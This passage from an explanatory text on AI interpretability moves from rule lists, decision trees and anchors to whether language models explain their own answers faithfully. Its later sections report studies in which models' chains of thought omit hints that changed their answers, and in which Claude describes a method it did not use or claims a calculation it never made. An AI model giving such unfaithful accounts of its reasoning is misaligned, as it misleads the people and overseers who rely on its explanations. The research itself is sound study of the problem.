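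| Man of 19, no prior offences | applies | not reached | not reached | rearrest |
| Person of 22, two prior offences | fails | applies | not reached | rearrest |
| Person of 30, two prior offences | fails | fails | fails | no rearrest |

For the first two people, a single rule with two conditions explains the prediction. No rule applies to the third person, so explaining that prediction requires checking all three rules. At 30, this person is too old for the first two, and two offences are too few for the third.

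Age and prior offences determine this prediction regardless of the person's sex, even though the first rule mentions sex. Neither fact is enough alone, because a man of 19 with two prior offences would meet rule 1, and a person of 30 with five would meet rule 3. Together, the two facts are a minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of facts that guarantees the output but would no longer do so if any of them were removed. The list does not state this reason, so the reader has to work it out from the rules.

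Anyone who reads the list closely can also find oddities in it and object to them. For example, it predicts rearrest for a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record, because rule 1 covers only men and rule 2 starts at age 21.

### How CORELS chooses a list

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

objective = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

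where λ is the price of a rule. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a list of three rules misclassifies 35% of cases. Its objective is 0.35 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.38. A fourth rule would add another 0.01, so it would have to cut the error by more than one percentage point, to below 34%, to earn its place.

Trying every list would be very slow. For the Florida data, CORELS had about 122 candidate conditions, each with at most two parts, such as an age range and a sex. These can form 122 × 121 × 120, or about 1.8 million, ordered lists of three rules and nearly 25 billion of five. CORELS can discard most of these without checking them because later rules cannot change the decisions of earlier ones. If the first two rules of a list misclassify 37% of all cases, the list's objective will be at least 0.37 + 0.02 = 0.39, whatever rules follow. Once the program has found a list with an objective of 0.38, it can drop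 every list that begins with those two rules. According to Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, the search took less than a minute on the Florida data.

When the search ends, the program has proved that no other rule list built from its candidate conditions has a lower objective value on the training data. The proof does not cover lists that use other conditions, other kinds of model, or performance on people outside the training data.

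The penalty on rules also limits which patterns a list can include. With λ at 0.01, no rule in an optimal list can decide fewer than 1% of the training cases, because dropping such a rule would reduce the penalty by 0.01 and raise the error rate by less than that. An optimal list will therefore omit a pattern that holds only for a very small group, however reliable the pattern is.

### The comparison with COMPAS

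Angelino and colleagues compared their lists with COMPAS using data on 6,907 people from Broward County. They divided the data into ten parts and tested CORELS on each part after training it on the other nine. With λ at 0.005, the lists closely resembled the one above, except that the second age range was 21 to 22 and three of the ten lists had a fourth rule. The researchers counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of rearrest.

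On average, the rule lists classified 66.5% of people correctly and COMPAS 66.0%. Accuracy varied by nearly two points from one part of the data to another, so a half-point gap does not show that either is better. The comparison does show that COMPAS gained no accuracy on these data from its secrecy or its 130 or so factors. Rudin describes the three-rule list as using only age and past crimes, but its first rule also uses sex.

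Neither model predicted very well. About 46% of the people were charged with a new crime, so predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time. Both models also wrongly predicted rearrest more often for black people than for white people. Angelino and colleagues suggest this may be because the black people in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6. They argue that people can debate a model's fairness much more easily when they can read it, but they do not claim that their lists are fair.

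### Too many rules, or rules that are too long

A list of three rules is easy to understand, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues warn that the transparency of a rule-based model depends on its coverage and specificity. Adding rules lets a model cover more cases, and adding conditions makes a rule more specific. Both can improve predictions, but a model with too many rules, or very long ones, becomes hard to follow.

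In an ordered list, each rule also depends on the ones before it. Angelino and colleagues give a list, learned from New York police records, that predicts whether officers will find a weapon on someone they have stopped:

1. If the officer stopped the person because of a suspicious object, predict a weapon.
2. Otherwise, if the stop was on transit authority property, predict a weapon.
3. Otherwise, if it was on housing authority property, predict no weapon.
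4. Otherwise, if it was in Manhattan, predict a weapon.

If none of these applies, the list predicts no weapon. The fourth rule predicts a weapon for a stop in Manhattan only if none of the first three rules applies, a condition missing from its wording. For a Manhattan stop on housing authority property, without a suspicious object, the list predicts no weapon because the third rule comes first. The hundredth rule of a long list would have 99 such unstated exceptions. The order of the rules doesn't affect the output of the Florida list, but only because all three rules predict the same thing.

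One remedy is an unordered rule set, in which each rule applies independently of the others. In a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from rule sets than from ordered lists. However, the rules in a set can overlap and give conflicting predictions, so the model needs a way to resolve conflicts, and readers have to know what it is.

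Rudin says that older algorithms, which add conditions one at a time and then prune them, might use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. A better search can remove the extra conditions, but it cannot shorten a model whose subject needs many rules.

### How long people take to use rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which features of a rule set slow people down. They invented aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. The rules described which foods an alien liked in various situations or, in another version of the task, which drugs suited its symptoms. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, in the style of machine-learned ones.

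Participants answered three kinds of question. In simulation questions, they chose a recommendation that fitted the rules. In verification questions, they checked someone else's recommendation. In counterfactual questions, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), had concentrated on verification.

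There were six experiments, three for each version, with 150 recruits each. The first varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). The second varied the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5) and whether the rules gave them names. For example, a lender's rules might define "settled" as "has a steady job or owns a home" and then use the word "settled", or they might write out the phrase each time. The third varied how often the same input appeared. The estimated effects on the time people took to reach a correct answer were:

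| Change to the rules | Drug version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
| One more appearance of an input | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

New concepts and naming them had statistically significant effects in both versions. Lines and output terms had significant effects in only one, and repetition had no significant effect in either. People took eight or nine seconds longer with 10 lines than with 2, and about 24 seconds longer with five new concepts than with one.

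These figures suggest that the number of rules is a crude measure of difficulty. CORELS penalizes every rule equally, but a line that introduced a new term would be far harder for a reader than an ordinary one. The figures also complicate Michalski's advice to build descriptions from single chunks. A chunk that the reader already knows may help, but the participants had to learn each new one before they could use it, and they were faster without the names.

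None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, possibly because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty appeared as extra time. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 recruits. The results therefore describe people who could already use such rules, in sets of about ten lines at most. They provide little evidence of how the other recruits would have done or how anyone would handle 200 rules.

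In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took people 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. A rejected loan applicant who asks what would have changed the decision is asking this harder kind of question, even if the lender's rules are short.

### Rules that leave out their reasons

A person can follow a rule without knowing why it is a good one. William Clancey, who had worked on Mycin, made this criticism in 1983 in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. One of his examples was a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth, and doctors think this harm is worth avoiding. The rule includes neither the biology nor the judgement, so a doctor who asked the program to justify its advice would get only the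 age limit.

The missing reason matters in unusual cases. If a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work, a doctor who knows that the rule is meant to prevent stained teeth can see that saving the child's life is more important. Someone who knows only the rule has no basis for making an exception, or for deciding whether to make one for a child a week short of eight.

Mycin's answer was still faithful, because the program did use the age limit. It explained the program's behaviour but not the medical reason for the limit. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not of how the world works, and Mycin did well by that standard. A doctor deciding whether to take its advice also needs to know the medical reason.

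With learned rules, there may be no expert who can supply the reason. Clancey could find out why the tetracycline rule existed by asking a doctor, but the algorithm selected the ages in the Florida list because they lowered its objective. Angelino and colleagues warn against basing policy on their lists, which are predictive rather than causal models. The second rule does not show that being 22 makes anyone offend, or what would happen if a court treated people of that age differently.

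### Conditions that make no difference

Each path from the top of a decision tree to an endpoint reads as one long rule, so trees seem to offer the same advantage as rules. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+". Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) quote this remark in *On Explaining Decision Trees* but show that many paths contain conditions with no bearing on the output.

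Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job and a clean payment record, and also anyone who owns a home and has a guarantor. A decision tree for this policy might check the job first, then the payment record, then the home, then the guarantor. An applicant with a steady job, a missed payment, a home and a guarantor would go through all four checks and be approved. Read as an explanation, this path lists the missed payment as a reason for approval, even though the home and the guarantor together are enough for approval, regardless of job or payment record.

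Trimming the tree does not fix this, because other applicants need the questions that this one does not. The problem also grows with the number of inputs. Izza and colleagues proved that for policies of this form, with the inputs in pairs, a path can include every input even though two are enough. With 20 inputs, the path would list 18 unnecessary conditions.

Small trees also contain redundant conditions. Commercial software for optimal trees built one from a standard teaching example about whether to play tennis. Its path for a humid, overcast day listed both conditions, although an overcast sky settled the prediction at any humidity. In trees learned from public datasets, most paths were often redundant, and in some trees the redundant paths covered as much as 98% of all possible inputs. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), by the same three researchers, found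 redundancy even in trees that algorithms had made as small as possible and in trees that textbooks use as examples.

A program can remove the surplus conditions from a path in negligible time. It drops each condition in turn and restores it only if the remaining conditions no longer rule out every path to the opposite answer. This produces a reason with nothing left to drop, though a different and shorter one may exist. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the shortest possible reason in a tree, called a minimum sufficient reason, is NP-complete.

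Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not call decision trees interpretable if interpretability means giving succinct explanations. The condition matters because a clerk can still follow a redundant tree, answering the lender's four questions and reaching the right result. But the redundancy makes the path a poor explanation of the decision. In medicine, for example, unnecessary symptoms in an explanation could distract a doctor from the ones that matter.

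The three researchers suspect that rule lists have similar problems. In a small example from the Florida list, a reader who checks the 30-year-old against each rule comes across a condition about sex that doesn't affect the result.

### Short rules and convincing rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people prefer shorter rules, as might be expected if shorter rules are easier to follow. They asked people which of two rules was more plausible, defined as more likely to be accepted by the user. The rules were about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that applied to a similar number of cases. In one pair, the shorter rule said that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, while the longer rule relied on its gill size, stalk surface, single ring and spore colour.

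In about 1,000 judgements on 158 pairs of rules, people tended to prefer the longer rules about cities and mushrooms. The correlation between length and preference was 0.20 for cities and 0.37 for mushrooms, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People showed no significant preference for shorter or longer rules about traffic and films.

People may prefer longer rules because they misunderstand the word "and". Each added condition narrows the cases a rule covers, but people sometimes think extra detail makes a statement more probable. Among people who passed test questions about "and", the preference for longer rules about cities disappeared. The preference for longer rules about mushrooms weakened only slightly, to 0.28, so the misunderstanding cannot fully explain it.

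Michalski's distinction between two kinds of rule offers another explanation. The rule "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to tell elephants from other animals, but it describes them poorly. A longer description that adds the size, grey skin, tusks and big ears identifies the animal no better, but it gives a much fuller picture. Doctors in a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short.

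People can also be convinced by a rule's accuracy without considering how few cases support it. In a further experiment, the researchers showed people pairs of rules, with the number of films each rule covered and how often it was right. In one pair, the first rule predicted that English-language films would have bad ratings and was right about 518 of 995 films, or 52%. The second covered only English-language films from 2010 and was right about 29 of 55, or 53%, but this percentage is far less certain because it comes from so few films. Across the pairs, people favoured rules with higher percentages and took no significant account of the number of films.

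The participants were not experts, and the researchers deliberately chose topics on which participants could not easily judge whether a rule was true. The experiments therefore measured how plausible people found the rules rather than whether they could follow them. Studies of whether people can follow a model have mostly favoured small models. In 2011 Huysmans and colleagues found that people answered questions about larger models more slowly and less accurately. A lender might choose longer rules if it wanted applicants to accept its decisions, and shorter ones if it wanted applicants to be able to check them.

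### Using rules to explain black boxes

Because people find rules readable, researchers have also tried to turn black boxes into rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite work on this from as early as 1995. One approach, rule extraction, can start from inside the network and replace each unit with rules that have the same effect. Take the simplified lender's formula: −1, plus 2 for a steady job, plus 1 for a home, minus 3 for any missed payment, with approval at 0 or more. Checking all eight combinations gives an exact rule list:

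1. If the applicant has missed a payment, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has a steady job, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant owns a home, approve.

Anyone else gets a refusal. A reader can use the list to reproduce every decision without arithmetic. But a unit with 30 yes-or-no inputs can receive more than a billion combinations of them, and the rules for units deep in a network refer to other units. If an analyst replaces each reference with that unit's own rules, the result can become far too long to read.

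Rule extraction can also be done without examining the network's internals, by training a rule learner on its outputs. The extracted rules are a surrogate model, with the same problems of fidelity and faithfulness as any other surrogate.

Anchors avoid the problem of length by explaining one decision at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced them in 2018. An anchor is a rule that holds the black box's output nearly fixed, so that changes to anything the rule does not mention seldom alter it. Let b be the black box, x the case to explain, A a rule that x satisfies, and z a randomly altered version of x. The rule is an anchor if

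P(b(z) = b(x), given that z satisfies A) ≥ τ

The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and τ is a threshold the analyst sets, often 0.95. The analyst can only estimate the precision from a sample, so the method also requires high confidence that the true precision reaches the threshold.

Suppose the lender's network refuses someone who has missed two payments, and the analyst tries the rule "two or more missed payments". The analyst generates 1,000 altered applications that satisfy the rule but vary in income, employment and everything else. If the network refuses 970 of them, the estimated precision is 97%, and the rule qualifies. The rule "income below 50,000" would not qualify if a similar test led to only 700 refusals. When several rules qualify, the method looks for the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of cases a rule applies to.

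An anchor is a looser version of a sufficient reason, which must guarantee the refusal in every possible case. The 30 approved applications in the example are exceptions the applicant would not hear about. Precision also depends on how the analyst alters the applications. If many of the altered versions describe unrealistic people, such as 19-year-olds with 30 years of employment, the 97% may not hold for real applicants.

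Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors helped people predict a model's output on new cases more accurately and more quickly. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) tested whether anchors also helped people make better decisions. They gave 300 participants 50 descriptions of individuals each. Half the participants predicted whether each individual had a high income, and the other half, whose descriptions came from the Florida data, predicted whether each would reoffend. Participants saw either no AI prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an anchor.

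Seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate about income, but adding the anchor made no significant further difference. On reoffending, neither the predictions nor the anchors significantly improved accuracy. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The two studies are compatible, since a person can learn from an anchor what the model will predict next without learning whether the model is right. Of the 200 people who saw AI predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those had seen no anchors.

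## Language models that explain their own answers

An analyst builds a surrogate model or an anchor from outside the black box, but a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, can produce an explanation itself. A lender could give it a loan application and get back a decision, a paragraph of reasons and answers to the applicant's questions. The network could still have billions of weights that nobody can follow.

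### A black box that communicates

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, proposed categories that help to place such a system. They had searched the proceedings of AI and cognitive science conferences from 2007 to 2016. Researchers, they found, sometimes used words like "explain" for how a system works and sometimes for how it handled a particular input. They distinguished three types of system:

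- In an opaque system, users cannot see how inputs lead to outputs, because the owner keeps this secret or because looking inside would not help.
- In an interpretable system, users can study and understand the mathematics, for instance by comparing the weights in a regression.
- A comprehensible system outputs symbols, such as words or pictures, along with each answer, and users work out from them how the answer relates to the input.

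For example, a comprehensible system that labels a photograph "factory" might also list the objects in it, which a user would recognise as things often found in factories.

A comprehensible system need not be interpretable. Doran and colleagues compare such a system to a doctor who tells a patient which test results point to a disease but not how the tests work. The same doctor can take other doctors through the technical steps from symptoms to diagnosis, which is more like an interpretable model. Besold and Uckelman later noted that a comprehensible system's inner workings may be hidden, making it a "communicating black box".

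Doran and colleagues objected that interpretable and comprehensible systems both leave the reasoning to the user, and two users with different background knowledge might explain the same output differently. They added a fourth type, the "truly explainable" system, which itself builds a line of reasoning from features that people understand. They imagined a reasoning program that would combine the listed objects with stored knowledge about factories to deduce why the label fits.

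The lender's language model is opaque, but it is also comprehensible because it outputs words. It even seems to be truly explainable, because the applicant receives a finished argument. It would also meet the definition of explainability from Mumuni and Mumuni, who count question-answering as one way a model can describe what informs its decisions.

However, both definitions require an account of the model's own decision, and a fluent argument for refusing a loan might have nothing to do with why the model refused it. Likewise, the reasoning program that Doran and colleagues imagined might deduce the label "factory" from the machines in the photograph even though the network had relied on the colour of the walls.

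### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

Suppose the lender's model has learned, from a quirk in old records, to refuse everyone who types their name in capital letters and approve everyone else. An applicant with two missed payments types her name in capitals and is refused. The explanation "You have missed two payments" would be plausible but unfaithful, since the model would have approved her if she had typed her name normally. "You typed your name in capitals" would be faithful, but she would probably think it was a mistake.

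Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need one. Checking whether users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

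Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness on the model itself, usually by changing something and comparing the effect with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail at least one such test, and they call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather measure how faithful explanations are for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

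Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written after a decision, this text can affect the answer, because the model generates each new word from all the text before it. People might therefore expect the chain of thought to be faithful.

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave language models prompts with added material that favoured a particular answer, then checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes the result as foundational and reports that the added material shifted the answers significantly, while the stated reasoning did not mention it. The models tested are now several generations old.

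In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied this kind of test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They put hints in the prompt, selected the cases where a hint had changed the answer, and measured how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. They too reported that models often used hints without acknowledging them.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small models and three sets of questions. Suppose a model first answers B. The researchers then add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" and ask again. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the reasoning mentions the professor. They also tried two less obvious hints, one hidden in formatting code and one that marked the suggested option with black squares.

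For every combination of model, set of questions and hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought that led to a changed answer left out the hint. When the hint was the formatting code or the black squares, nearly all left it out. These figures are approximate because another language model judged whether each text mentioned the hint, and it agreed with the researchers' labels only 80% of the time.

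Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of this is incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. A network performs a huge number of operations, so any short text about its computation has to leave most of them out. They reasoned that if a model left out the hint only because the text was short, some of the other texts it could have produced should mention it. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group of 16 would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. With the less obvious hints, additional responses made little difference.

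The 90% figure is less reassuring for a refused applicant, who gets only one letter, because it describes groups of 16 responses. If each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, a group of 16 would still contain at least one mention about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶).

The omission also matters more than most because the hint is the only difference between the prompt that produced B and the one that produced C. Reasoning that omits the hint may be accurate in every sentence and still not answer the contrastive question "Why C and not B?"

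Zaman and Srivastava show that a chain of thought can help produce a model's answer even when it omits the hint. They replaced each chain of thought that had failed the hint test with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. They also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

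In the hint experiments, researchers compare a model's reasoning with its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, sometimes lets them compare an explanation with the computation itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers had the model add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Inside the network, they found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other determined that the last digit was 5, since 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

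When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 tens. The method is correct and the explanation is plausible, but it does not match the process the researchers found.

Checking sums could not have revealed the mismatch, because both methods give 95. Jacovi and Goldberg report that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Addition is a counterexample, because a pupil who carries the 1 and a network that combines an estimate with a last digit can give the same answer to every sum.

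Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. The model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance, and it developed a different method. If so, giving an account that people recognise as an explanation is a separate ability from describing the process accurately, and a model can be excellent at the first while having little of the second.

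Anthropic says that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Researchers needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. The method can reveal a process that the model's explanation omitted, but it cannot rule out that other processes were also involved.

The same tools showed that written reasoning is sometimes faithful. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the network computing the square root of 64, as it had written. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model could not easily calculate, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the final answer, the model sometimes worked backwards. In one case, the hint was 4 and the last step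 was to multiply by 5, so the model gave the cosine as 0.8 to reach 4, but presented this value as a step towards finding the answer.

### Explanations that help people predict a model

These experiments test for particular failures. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked instead how much useful information a model's explanations contain. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason, the observer should be better able to predict its diagnosis for a younger patient with the same symptoms.

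They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. Five other language models played the observer. Each saw the tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculated

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

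If observers were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped the observers. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to about 37%, so the best explanations corrected roughly a third of the observers' mistakes. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations draw partly on information that outsiders lack.

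But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after seeing them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, anyone who believed this explanation would have predicted that the model would continue again, but it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

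Mayne and colleagues found that when models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely if the two cases differed in education, but no more likely than usual if they differed in sex, race or age. They did not find that explanations mainly hid social bias, and they think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the information most relevant to the task.

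Their measure captures one part of faithfulness. An explanation that helps an observer predict a model's answers must reflect which facts about a case matter to the model, but it need not describe how the model combines them. For example, someone who believed that Claude adds by carrying the 1 could predict its sums well even if Claude computes them another way.

### Training a model to describe itself

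Models may learn to explain by imitating people, but developers could instead train them on explanations that researchers have checked. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with hints such as "Hint: A", removed the hints, and recorded whether and how its answers changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results. In another task, the copy had to predict what would happen if the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a different prompt.

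For comparison, they trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right:

| Model that gives the explanation | Removing a hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. Training greatly improved its predictions, and Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain it. Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

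Because training had altered the copy, it was, strictly speaking, describing the original model rather than itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens when the two models behave differently. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it. The copy is then trained to give the explanation "My answer would change from A to B." During training, the copy's behaviour shifts slightly, and it now answers B either way. If the copy had only memorised its training explanations, it would repeat the outdated one.

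The model's explanations usually matched its new behaviour, even though every training example had described the old behaviour. The researchers tested questions with hints, moral judgements of people's stories, and refusals of requests. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. This happened only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its behaviour close to the original. Without that constraint, its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own.

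Guo and colleagues then replaced activity inside the network. When this shifted the model's answers, its explanations tended to shift in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the constraint. This suggests that the explanations came to depend on much of the same computation as the answers. That dependence seems to be missing when Claude describes carrying the 1.

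In both studies the models answered narrow questions, such as what would change if a hint were removed, and the researchers could check every answer by running the model again. But a paragraph explaining why someone was refused a loan makes many claims at once, and nobody has a list of correct explanations to train on. Li and colleagues say that people should always validate such self-descriptions with stricter methods when the stakes are high.

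### Reporting a planted thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asks whether models can report on their internal states without special training. An accurate report is not enough, since a model may correctly describe itself as a "transformer-based language model" only because its developers trained it to produce those words. Lindsey therefore requires that the report depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The model must also not be able to infer the state from its own earlier output. Finally, it must represent the state internally as its own, a condition for which Lindsey has only indirect evidence.

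Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, needed a known internal state, so he planted one. To represent text in capital letters, for instance, he recorded a model's internal activity on a prompt in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and linked the thought to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before the planted concept had affected its text, so it could not have inferred this from what it had written.

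When Lindsey planted a concept at the right depth in the network and at the right strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models he tested, detected and named it about 20% of the time. He stresses that models still usually fail, and that they may make up the other details in their reports.

Later work supports the finding that models can detect a planted concept but gives more reason to doubt what they report about it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. The ability was strongest in models trained further to act as assistants. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the experiment with large open-source models, which often detected that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the concept. They tended to guess common,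 concrete words such as "apple".

Training may help here too. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on such reports correctly named a planted concept, "volcano", that this training had not included.

These experiments show that a model's report can depend on its internal state and need not be pure imitation, but they fall far short of what a refused loan applicant needs. A planted concept is a single, artificially strong signal, while many ordinary signals may contribute to a loan decision. A model that could report only that something unusual had influenced its decision could not tell the applicant what it was.

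### People also misreport their reasons

Human explanations raise the same doubt, as Lipton notes when he compares models with the brain. He cites journalists and social scientists who found that hiring and college admissions decisions attributed to qualities such as "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He warns that developers who train systems to give satisfying explanations could, deliberately or not, reproduce this behaviour on a large scale.

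A model's rationalisations are not acceptable just because people rationalise too. Besold and Uckelman note that many people are good at rationalising their decisions afterwards, but that we do not generally count these rationalisations as adequate explanations. Models are also easier to study than people in one respect. An investigator cannot make a loan officer forget an applicant and judge the same file again under a different name, but anyone with access to the lender's model can run that test thousands of times.

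### Reasons that can be checked

An unfaithful account can still be a good justification. The schoolbook method proves that 36 plus 59 is 95 even though Claude didn't add the numbers that way, and a reader can check each step without knowing anything about the network. Similarly, Lipton argues that a system that supports its diagnosis by pointing to similar cases can help a doctor even if the cases reveal nothing about how the system works. When people only need to know whether an answer is right and can check the reasons themselves, it may not matter whether the model used those reasons.

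A loan refusal is different, because no calculation can show that it was the right answer. Lipton suggests that an explanation of such a decision should make claims that could turn out to be false, and that people should be able to contest them and get the decision changed. Suppose the woman who typed her name in capitals receives a letter about her two missed payments and proves that the bank recorded them by mistake. Correcting the record would get her the loan if the model had based its refusal on the payments. But it based the refusal on the capitals, so she could have the record corrected, apply again with her name in capitals and be refused again.

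## Definitions that give the two words other meanings

Most authors discussed so far who separate the two words use "interpretability" for how a model works, but Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "explainability" for that. He wrote the report for NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and argues that psychologists already distinguish explaining from interpreting in a way that designers of AI systems could adopt.

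Broniatowski defines an explanation as a description of the mechanism that led to an output. It is usually detailed and technical, and it often helps someone improve the system. He defines an interpretation as what the output means to a person, given the system's purpose and the person's own goals and values. His example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's program has detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver needs to take the car to a mechanic, which the driver can do without knowing anything about fuel flow.

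In this sense, the lender's neural network could be interpretable even though nobody can follow its weights. Loan officers and applicants would only need to understand what its outputs mean for the decisions they make.

### Gist and verbatim representations

Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, an account of memory and decision-making by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd. According to the theory, people store the same information in several forms. A verbatim representation keeps the exact details, while a gist representation keeps the basic meaning. Someone who reads that there is a 6% chance of rain may store both the number and "almost no chance of rain". People form the two representations in parallel and do not derive the gist from the details. When they make a decision, they prefer to use the least precise representation that still lets them tell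 their options apart.

A gist draws on what the person knows, so it is more than a rounded number. Suppose two programs sort online accounts into malicious and harmless, and each type makes up half the accounts. One program is right 52.4% of the time and the other 26.7%. A novice would choose the first, but an expert would see that it is hardly better than tossing a coin, and that reversing every answer from the second would make it right 73.3% of the time. For the expert, the gist is that the first program has almost no predictive value and the second has some.

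Broniatowski identifies interpretations with gists. He places explanations closer to verbatim representations, although he does not treat the two as identical.

### Advice against antibiotics

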